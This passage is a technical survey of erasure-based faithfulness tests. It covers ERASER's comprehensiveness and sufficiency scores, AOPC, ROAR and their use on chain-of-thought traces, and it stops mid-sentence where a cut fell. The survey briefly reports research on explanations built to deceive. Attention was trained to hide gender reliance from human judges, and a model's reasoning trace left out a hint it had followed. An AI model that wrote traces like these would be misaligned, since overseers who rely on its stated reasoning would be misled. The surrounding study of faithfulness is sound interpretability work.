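# Erasure-based faithfulness metrics and the truncation and corruption tests of reasoning traces

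## Testing an explanation by taking it away

An erasure-based faithfulness test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's output by removing whatever the explanation identifies as important, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers developed these tests between about 2016 and 2021 for text classifiers, which assign labels to text, and the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words. From 2023 they applied the same design to large language models, where the explanation is the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before it answers. They cut that reasoning short, add mistakes to it, reword it or replace it with filler, and check whether the answer stays the same.

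### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Researchers distinguish it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, because an explanation can be convincing without being faithful.

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a classifier to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and it labelled 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. One review praises the acting and the depth of the characters in a film set during the Second World War, and ends with the score 7/10. The classifier rated it positive. An editing program then changed 7/10 to 4/10, leaving the praise and every other word as they were, and the classifier switched to negative.

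If a highlighting tool had explained the first verdict by marking "impressed", "outstanding" and "fun", most readers would accept the explanation, but it would leave out the score, which could reverse the verdict by itself, and it might mark words that the classifier hardly used. The edit shows that a low score could override the praise, but the praise may still have had some influence. Deleting the praise and keeping the 7/10 would test whether the label depends on it. However, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews where a very small edit had been enough to flip the label, and numerical scores were among the items that the program changed far more often than their frequency would predict. They concluded that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when a score is present.

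Real highlighting tools make this kind of error. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted an invented token into some training texts so that the token alone determined the label. On test examples containing the token, models trained with it labelled at least 99.7% correctly, while models trained without it scored 50%, which is chance. This confirmed that the first group relied on the token, so the researchers knew what a tool should highlight. One popular method, which multiplies the gradient of the output by the numerical representation of each word, ranked the token first every time for an LSTM, an older type of network. For BERT, a newer type, it did so in only 29% of cases on a set of short film-review sentences.

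People can't be relied on to notice a misleading explanation either. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. They highlighted words by attention weight, a number inside the model that many researchers take to show what it focuses on. For some models, they added a training penalty that pushed attention off words such as "she" and "Mr". Accuracy stayed at about 96%, against 93.3% for a comparable model that never saw the gender words, so the penalised models were still using gender. Three graduate students judged 50 predictions under each kind of highlighting. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the ordinary highlights and none with the manipulated ones. They also rated the manipulated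 highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. The panel was tiny, but its judgments show that such deception is possible.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". To show why faithfulness matters, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need explanations.

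They also rule out a less direct kind of human evidence, whether users make better decisions when they see the explanation. Their counterexample is an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

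### What removal can show about a rationale

All the tests use the model's own behaviour as evidence. If an explanation names what mattered, removing what it names should change the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance and credits that circumstance with the difference in outcome. The paper also shows that 26 existing explanation methods work by simulating the removal of inputs. If such a method finds important words by blanking them out, and the test blanks out words in the same way, the test won't expose a flaw in the blanking because the flaw affects both.

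The older tests examine a rationale, a snippet of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that scores each rationale twice, once with the rationale removed from the input and once with everything else removed. Many methods instead give every word a numerical weight (a heat map), and the tester takes the few highest-weighted words as the rationale. Either kind of explanation implies that some parts of the input matter more than others. If that ranking is right, deleting the top-ranked words should change the output, and deleting the bottom-ranked words should leave it roughly the same.

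Jacovi and Goldberg sort the field's tests by the assumption each makes. Some tests assume that two models that always make the same predictions also reason the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Removal tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. They report this assumption without endorsing it.

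Independence could fail if, for example, the praise in the film review and the 7/10 were each enough for a classifier to give a positive label. Deleting either one would leave the label in place, so a tester who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The opposite error occurs when two items work only as a pair. Bastings and colleagues trained models on texts where a token fixed the label only if a second token was also present, and the models learned this rule almost perfectly. Deleting either token removes the clue, so each appears to account for the whole effect. The "7" and the "10" of a score in a real review presumably behave similarly.

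### What changes when the explanation is a chain of thought

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and applied removal tests to traces by cutting, corrupting, paraphrasing and replacing them. In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its trace, the model multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2%. The experimenters then append a request for the single most likely answer. The model's input now consists of the question, the trace and the request, and the experimenters record the probability the model gives each answer option.

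So a trace is the model's own output, fed back to it as input. It also doesn't rank its parts by importance. Nothing in the television trace indicates that the multiplication mattered more than the restatement of the question, or that either mattered more than the question itself. A rationale marks some words as more important than others, which gives the tester a prediction to check, but with a trace the tester has to supply the hypothesis. Lanham and colleagues therefore designed each of their tests to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and they do not treat any single test as proof of faithfulness.

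They first test for post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the answer is settled. The trace always comes before the answer on the page, but they point out that this order does not make the trace a cause of the answer. The question is still in the input, and the model may be able to answer from it alone.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the prompt influences the answer through the trace. Its example of a failure is a prompt with a misleading hint. The model switches to the answer the hint suggests, but writes almost the same trace as before and doesn't mention the hint. Reading the trace would not reveal the problem, because a trace can contain everything needed to reach an answer even if the model did not rely on it. Testing whether the model relied on the trace requires altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

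Even then, reliance differs from faithfulness. A model might depend heavily on its trace and still leave out a consideration that shaped the answer. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues allow that reasoning written after the fact could happen to describe correctly how the model reached its answer. They still argue for testing reliance because a trace that influences the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful. That seems right, but it means a removal test provides only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

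### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Papers at the time kept showing by counterexample that particular explanation methods were unfaithful, and the two expected this to go on indefinitely. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it leaves out information, so on some inputs it will differ from the model's reasoning. Every method therefore fails a strict yes-or-no test, which makes the test useless for choosing between methods.

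Jacovi and Goldberg propose assessing how faithful an explanation is, and where. One approach grades a method separately for each model and task, since a method might work well for the sentiment of film reviews and badly for question answering. The other grades it by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that a user could trust the explanation of one decision even if the method is unreliable elsewhere. A test score therefore applies only to the model, task and inputs that produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg give no formula and leave the exact criteria as a challenge to the field.

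*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that |o − p| ≤ ξ, where p is the change in output score that the explanation predicts when a word is removed, o is the observed change, and ξ is a tolerance that the tester sets. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered input. Without validity, agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the observed change may come from the input being unfamiliar to the model.

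The tolerance gives Jacovi and Goldberg's "degree" a number, at least for explanations that assign scores to words. A chain of thought is harder to fit in because it contains no p, meaning no statement of how far the answer should move if a given step is removed. Madsen and colleagues count chains of thought as failing on agreement, arguing that ordinary training does nothing to tie the written text to the computation behind the answer. That argument concerns what training guarantees, so experiments are still needed to find out whether a particular model relies on a particular trace.

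### The choices in a removal test

Covert and colleagues describe each removal-based explanation method by three choices: how it removes inputs, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises each input's influence. Testing an explanation involves similar choices, and testing a reasoning trace involves one more that did not arise with classifiers. Two experimenters can test the same explanation of the same model and reach different conclusions because they made different choices.

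The tester first decides what to remove. For a rationale, the candidates come from the explanation itself. For a trace, the tester might remove the ending, a single step or the whole text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) corrupts the first, middle and final thirds of a chain separately to test whether position makes a difference.

A replacement function determines what goes in place of the removed part. It may leave nothing and close up the neighbouring words, or insert a mask token (a special symbol that marks a blank), an average value or filler text. For a reasoning trace, it may also insert a false step or a paraphrase. Each option risks creating an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, so training does not determine how the model responds. The output may then change because the evidence is missing or because the replacement is odd.

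With traces, the tester must also decide whether the model may continue writing after the edit. This choice didn't arise in the older tests because a classifier only returns a label. Lanham and colleagues ask for the answer immediately after cutting a trace short, but let the model continue after they insert a mistake. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes all the later ones. In the paraphrase test of *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a second model rewords the first three quarters of the trace and the tested model then finishes it. A model that may continue has a chance to correct a planted error, while one that may not has to answer from an incomplete trace.

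The tester can score the result by counting how often the answer changes or by measuring how much probability the original answer loses. The second measure is finer, because the model's confidence can fall a long way before the answer changes. *The Reliance Hypothesis* uses this measure, putting the original answer back after the edited trace and computing the probability that the model assigns to it. The tester also has to decide whether to include samples the model got wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* keeps only samples whose final answer was correct, in order to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. A test restricted in this way can't measure how faithful the explanations of wrong answers are. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using correct labels in faithfulness tests at all, because a wrong prediction needs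 a faithful explanation just as much as a right one.

Finally, the score needs a baseline. A fall of 0.2 in probability might be large or trivial, depending on what happens when the tester removes other material of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report results for randomly ranked words beside those for the explanation. For traces, the natural baseline is the question-only control, which is the model's answer to the same question with no trace supplied. Under the rule in *The Last Word Often Wins*, if the trace raises accuracy over this control by no more than a small threshold, the tester cannot treat an answer that stays the same when the trace is corrupted as evidence about the trace, because the model could have answered from the question alone.

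## Scoring an extracted rationale by comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have become the standard scores for testing whether a rationale is faithful. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester removes the rationale from the input, and sufficiency is the fall when the tester removes everything else. DeYoung and colleagues gave both scores their usual form in ERASER, a benchmark they built because researchers were using different datasets and measures, which made results hard to compare.

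### Seven datasets with human rationales

ERASER puts seven existing datasets into one format. Each contains texts, labels and the passages that people marked as support for the labels. Evidence Inference contains articles about clinical trials, labeled by whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or did neither. BoolQ pairs Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions, FEVER pairs claims with texts that support or refute them, and MultiRC contains reading questions that take several sentences to answer. The other three contain film reviews, multiple-choice common-sense questions (CoS-E) and pairs of short sentences (e-SNLI), labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Texts average 16 tokens (roughly, words) in e-SNLI and 4,761 in Evidence Inference.

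The overlap between a model's rationale and the human marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The marks can also be incomplete. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, who collected the original film-review rationales for *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), told their annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the supporting evidence in part of the data. This took medical professionals an average of 31 minutes per clinical-trial article.

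### The two formulas

Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 when the tester deletes the rationale, and it is 0.80 when the tester supplies the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. This rationale does well on both metrics, since high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a rationale that suffices gets a low score.

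The formulas use the model's predicted class, whether or not it is correct, so they don't require correct labels, in keeping with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice.

Both scores can range from −1 to 1. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model is more confident without the rationale than on the full text, which counts against the rationale. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the rationale alone than on the full text. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, take a negative sufficiency score as evidence that the rationale suffices.

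Neither formula limits the length of r, so the tester has to control it separately. If r were the whole review, sufficiency would be a perfect 0, and comprehensiveness would equal the difference between the model's output on the review and its output on an empty input.

The two scores can also differ because the text contains more than one piece of adequate evidence. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives an example from FEVER, where the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the source text states that she married four times, and the next describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. If a model can use either sentence, a rationale containing only the first will have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves the second in place. Glockner and colleagues think one adequate sentence is enough,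 so they assess their own model's rationales for sufficiency only. That is reasonable if the user wants to see a valid reason for the prediction, but finding everything that could have produced it requires comprehensiveness as well.

Both formulas assume the rationale is part of the input x. A free-text explanation that the model writes afterwards isn't in x, so there is nothing to delete. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes these scores as unsuitable for natural-language explanations.

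### Where the scores came from

Zaidan and colleagues deleted rationales to train a classifier well before anyone used deletion to test a rationale. One of them highlighted the phrases that supported the label in 1,800 film reviews, about eight or nine per review. For each review, they made several copies, called contrast examples, each missing one highlighted phrase. They trained a linear classifier to score the label lower on each copy than on the original, by at least a set margin. With their largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. ERASER makes the same comparison between a text and a copy without the rationale, but uses it to measure what a trained model relies on.

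They also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with the rationales removed, and others on the rationales alone. Both did worse than classifiers trained on full reviews, and those trained on the rationales alone did worst. The highlighted phrases contained much of the evidence, but a classifier still needed the rest of the review.

DeYoung and colleagues took the names of the two scores from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which studied systems where one network selects words and a second predicts the label from them. The paper set three conditions for a good rationale. Sufficiency requires the selected words to give the same label probabilities as the full text. Comprehensiveness requires the remaining words to leave the label more uncertain than the selected words do, by at least a fixed amount. Compactness requires the selection to be short,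 a limit the two ERASER formulas lack, and to consist of few separate pieces.

Comprehensiveness was introduced to rule out a failure called degeneration. Suppose the selecting network picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predicting network can then work out the label from the word's position alone. The selection is sufficient and as short as possible, but it doesn't explain the label. All the evidence is still in the unselected words, so testing whether the label can be predicted from them will reveal the failure.

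Yu and colleagues ran that test by training another predictor on the leftover words. On short beer reviews, one version of their system reached 87.0% accuracy from the selected words, but the extra predictor reached 85.8% from the leftovers. When they trained the selector to leave as little evidence behind as possible, accuracy was 85.3% from the selected words and 73.6% from the leftovers.

DeYoung and colleagues dropped the extra predictor. In ERASER, the model under test reads the full text, the rationale alone, and the text left after removing the rationale, so the scores measure how that model responds, not how much information the remaining words contain. ERASER exempts systems that select words first and predict from the selection alone from these scores. It treats them as faithful by construction, provided the selecting and predicting networks are independent, and scores them only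 on agreement with human rationales. The degenerate selector shows that this can guarantee little. Its predicting network uses only the selected word, but a reader who sees that word learns nothing about why the text is negative.

### Turning word weights into a score

When an explanation method only gives weights to tokens, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-weighted tokens as the rationale, up to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset, and then apply the two formulas. This needs only two extra runs of the model per text, but the result depends on the length cut-off, and they acknowledge that having to pick one is a drawback.

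Their alternative is to average over several cut-offs, an idea they took from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared heatmaps, which rank the regions of an image by importance. They replaced squares of nine by nine pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the classifier's score after each replacement. After 100 squares they had altered 15.7% of the image. If a heatmap is good, the score should fall early, so they averaged the fall over all the steps to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

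They ran the same procedure with the squares in random order as a baseline. On one image collection, the heatmaps based on sensitivity to small pixel changes did worse than this baseline.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, always starting again from the full text. They use percentages because their texts differ so much in length. Their averaged comprehensiveness is:

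AOPC = (1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σ [m(x) − m(x without r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| = 5 is the number of bins, and r_k contains the tokens up to and including bin k. Averaged sufficiency has the same form, but with r_k kept instead of removed.

Suppose the classifier's output for the film review falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 as the tester removes the five shares. The falls from 0.90 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, which total 1.55. In Samek and colleagues' formula, step 0 is the untouched image, so it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If step 0 means the same here, the score is 1.55 / 6, or about 0.26. A tester who averages only the five deletions gets 0.31. In the sufficiency version, step 0 would mean keeping no tokens, so it could add a large fall. Anyone reporting an AOPC score should therefore state the bins and the divisor.

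Percentages don't make texts of different lengths fully comparable either. The top 1% is about 48 tokens in an average Evidence Inference article, enough for a sentence or two, but less than one token in e-SNLI.

### What the first results showed

DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by three methods. One used attention weights. Another used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each token's representation would alter the output. The third was LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. As a baseline they assigned random weights and averaged over ten runs. These are the AOPC scores for three of the datasets:

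| Ranking | Film reviews, comp. ↑ | Film reviews, suff. ↓ | FEVER, comp. ↑ | FEVER, suff. ↓ | e-SNLI, comp. ↑ | e-SNLI, suff. ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

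On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness on a scale that runs to 1, more than three times the random score of 0.058. On FEVER, attention was almost indistinguishable from random on both measures. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency score was worse than random, 0.583 against 0.487, so the classifier did better with randomly chosen words than with the ones that attention ranked highest. The published table gives no measure of spread, so small gaps, such as the one between 0.037 and 0.034, are impossible to interpret.

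LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in all three columns, but it also works by altering the input, so it may share the test's faults.

Agreement with human rationales gave a different ranking on the film reviews. Attention scored highest at 0.417, while LIME scored 0.280, close to the random-weight baseline of 0.259. Of the three methods, attention thus gave the most plausible highlights but had the lowest comprehensiveness.

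The results for the two datasets with the longest texts are harder to use. DeYoung and colleagues couldn't run BERT on them, so they used a weaker classifier, which had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.429 and 0.471. Comprehensiveness stayed below 0.05 for every method. On BoolQ, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the classifier was more confident when given LIME's selection than when given the whole passage. That would normally be an excellent score, but a classifier this poor may just be confused by long passages. Samek and colleagues had already pointed out that a random classifier will produce random heatmaps, so an explanation method can't be judged on a model that has learned little.

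### How the model affects the score

DeYoung and colleagues note that the scores depend on the underlying model, so they report the random baseline. Later work showed how large this dependence can be.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied both measures to human rationales from six datasets, and many scored poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate model in most of their tests. In five of the six datasets, the same rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with simple classifiers such as logistic regression, so the difference came from the models.

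A model's default answer can also distort the scores. One of the datasets contains Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, and the model predicts "no attack" when it receives an empty input. Harmless comments contain no attack to mark, so people mark little or nothing in them. An empty rationale for such a comment therefore has perfect sufficiency.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by also running the model on an empty input. They call the drop in the model's output between the full text and the empty input the null difference, and they express each score relative to it. In the earlier example, the classifier gave 0.90 on the full review and 0.80 on the rationale alone. If it gives 0.20 on an empty input, the rationale recovers 0.60 of a possible 0.70, or 86%. If it gives 0.75 on an empty input, the rationale recovers 0.05 of a possible 0.15, or 33%. The ERASER sufficiency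 score is 0.10 in both cases.

Perfect explanations of different models can get different scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models that each add up four weighted features. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when all the features are present, and the weights are the true explanation of each model. Removing features one at a time, from the largest weight down, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by a total of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model gets the better score only because it relies on fewer features.

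Redundancy also lowers the highest possible score. The third toy model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, just as the FEVER classifier might need only one sentence about Crawford's marriages. Deleting only one member of a pair doesn't change the model's output, and no ordering of the features can score above 0.6.

Trained classifiers differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest AOPC that any ordering could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared AOPC across models, and they consider those conclusions unsafe. Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering could get on the same input and to rescale:

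normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score a perfect 1 for comprehensiveness. The exact calculation tries every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a search keeps a limited number of promising orderings at each step.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five large language models and compared the scores of LIME and a similar method before and after. They report that explanations often became less faithful even where the models stayed accurate. However, their formulas contain no normalisation. If removing layers makes a model spread its reliance over more words, comprehensiveness will fall even when the explanation is perfectly accurate, so their result may partly reflect a change in how the models use the input.

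### Variants and the original reservations

Later papers use the same two names for different calculations. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which changes the example's comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 0.67. Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency fall from 1, so a higher score is better and the example scores 0.90. Edin and colleagues compute sufficiency by removing tokens from lowest-ranked to highest-ranked until none are left, whereas DeYoung and colleagues keep at most half of the tokens.

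*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to models that write text. The tester prompts the model with only the selected sentences, or with everything except them, and a second model judges whether the new text still supports the original output. In this version the directions are reversed, so a faithful explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. The paper also notes that a language model may still produce plausible text from memory after the relevant sentences are removed, which limits what removal can do.

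DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and released the test data publicly, partly because they did not think the right measures were settled. In a footnote, they compare their AOPC scores with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new model after each round of deletion. ERASER avoids retraining by reusing the existing model, but that model learned from complete texts. The comprehensiveness test gives it texts with up to 50% of the words removed, and the sufficiency test gives it texts with 50% to 99% removed.

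## Whether lost evidence or unfamiliar input caused the drop

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that deletion tests break the usual machine learning assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. A high comprehensiveness score could therefore mean that the rationale mattered, or only that the model handles damaged text poorly.

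*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) illustrates the problem using a classifier that tells cows from camels. Suppose the classifier uses the camel's hump and the sand but ignores the sky. If a tester checks this by painting the sky one flat colour, the prediction may change because no training picture had such a sky. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the sky.

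### Retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues proposed training a model on damaged inputs before testing it on them. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works on images as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images. Use the explanation method under test to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour value. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
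3. Train new classifiers on each altered training set, starting from random weights.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set, averaged over five training runs.

Lower accuracy after pixels are removed indicates a better explanation method. Two baselines removed pixels at random or in an order set by an edge detector. Neither baseline uses the model, so an explanation method should beat both.

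Replacing pixels in random order shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. When the experimenters replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The destroyed information therefore accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest came from its inability to use the information that remained.

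These figures are also a problem for the random baseline that DeYoung and colleagues report beside their scores. If random deletion already lowers accuracy to 0.5%, deleting the evidence that a perfect explanation identifies can barely lower it further.

### An experiment with sixteen features

To compare the two kinds of test where the right answer is known, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial examples with 16 features each:

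x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Here x is the list of features and y is the label. The random quantities z, η and ε change with every example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 values. Only the first four values in a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z, which determines the label. The noise η affects the features roughly ten times as strongly as z does.

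Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in three orders: the four informative features first, all features at random, and the four informative features last. The last order is the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, accuracy still fell fairly quickly in that order, so a deletion test would have rated a completely wrong ranking as good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They conclude that ROAR evaluates the ranking correctly.

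But the formula can be read another way. The twelve "uninformative" features contain no z, but they do contain η, the noise that swamps z in the other four, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise. For example, if one feature equals z/10 + η and another equals η, their difference is z/10. If a tester sets the second feature to zero, the output of a model that computes this difference becomes z/10 + η, which is mostly noise. The model did depend on that feature, so the deletion test was right about this model. A retrained model doesn't need the twelve features, because it can cancel the noise by comparing the informative four with one another. ROAR therefore measured which features are needed to predict the label, while the deletion test measured which ones the existing model used.

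The two tests also gave different results for three common explanation methods that Hooker and colleagues tried on ImageNet and two other image collections. The methods were gradients, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network). All three seemed to work without retraining, but with it they did worse than random at every share of pixels removed.

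Two other methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. Both compute an importance map for each of 15 noisy copies of a picture. VarGrad takes the variance of the maps, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, was no better than random.

The team also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. This is the retrained counterpart of ERASER's sufficiency score. The methods all had similar results, so this test was much less useful for distinguishing them.

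### Redundant features

ROAR tests new networks that have the same architecture as the original model but are not the networks that the explanations described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls further than under random removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

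Redundancy can therefore make a correct explanation look bad. Ross and colleagues' film-review classifier seemed not to use the rest of a review when it contained a score such as 7/10, so an explanation that highlights only the score would be faithful to the classifier. If a tester deletes the scores from all the reviews and retrains, the new classifier can learn from the praise and complaints instead, and accuracy may hardly change. A deletion test on the original classifier would have shown its dependence on the score. Retraining makes the altered input familiar, but it also lets the model learn substitutes that the original never used.

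Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and tried to fix this fault. They replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length. One of their examples is "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" and then "movie" leaves the second sentence intact, which is enough to reveal the sentiment.

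Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model and recomputes the importance scores on the new model before masking the next 10%. Tokens already masked stay masked. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model has to rely on something else, probably "liked", and a faithful method should now rank that word highly. On the 16-feature data, with the weights of a linear model as the explanation, Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, matched the ideal removal order exactly.

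To summarise each test in one number, they draw a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked, and compare it with the curve for random masking:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

RACU stands for "relative area between curves". Suppose that when a certain share of the input is masked, accuracy is 80% if the tokens are chosen at random and 60% if they are the ones the explanation ranks as most important. Masking everything leaves accuracy at 50%. The explanation therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points more than random masking does, out of a possible 30. A score at or below zero means the explanation method is no better than random.

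Madsen and colleagues applied the test to eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a larger pretrained network. In one dataset, the model has to detect diabetes from long health records. Gradients looked no better than random on this dataset under ordinary ROAR, but under the recursive version they scored 57.4% with the LSTM and 57.9% with RoBERTa. Records that long repeat the same information, so redundancy probably explains the difference.

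The ranking of methods depended on the task and the model. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task used in e-SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with the LSTM and 56.7% with RoBERTa, so a result for one architecture may not hold for another. Attention was among the better methods on most of the datasets, which conflicts with claims in earlier papers that it is unfaithful.

The repair is only partial, because masking 10% of tokens at a time can remove a word and its substitute too late or in the wrong order. On one set of synthetic reading questions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 65% after the experimenters masked the top 10% of tokens by gradient, about 30 tokens, in one step. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time with retraining after each, lowered it to 30%. Masking one token at a time is more accurate but takes far too much computation for long texts.

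Recomputing the scores also takes the test further from the original explanation. After the first round, the scores describe a retrained model, and by the ninth they describe one that has seen only a tenth of each text. Madsen and colleagues accept that the result applies to an architecture and not to a particular trained model. They used five random seeds to compute confidence intervals, which indicate roughly how much trained models might differ.

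### New information from the mask

A retrained model can learn from the pattern of deletions, a problem that deletion tests on a fixed model avoid. Madsen and colleagues describe a sentiment dataset in which the word "and" is slightly more common in positive texts. An explanation method computed for the correct label may mark "and" as important in positive texts but not in negative ones. If "and" is then masked only in the positive texts, every text that still contains it is negative. The retrained model can learn this rule, and its accuracy may rise even though the texts contain fewer words.

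They saw small rises of this kind, mostly on synthetic data. They think the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. Computing the explanation for the model's own prediction would not obviously help, since a good classifier's predictions nearly always match the labels.

The masks can also distort the score in a method's favour. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It states that processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from. Let A be an importance map, Ã a processed version of it, X the input and Z the model and explanation method that produced the map. If the processing uses nothing except the map itself, then:

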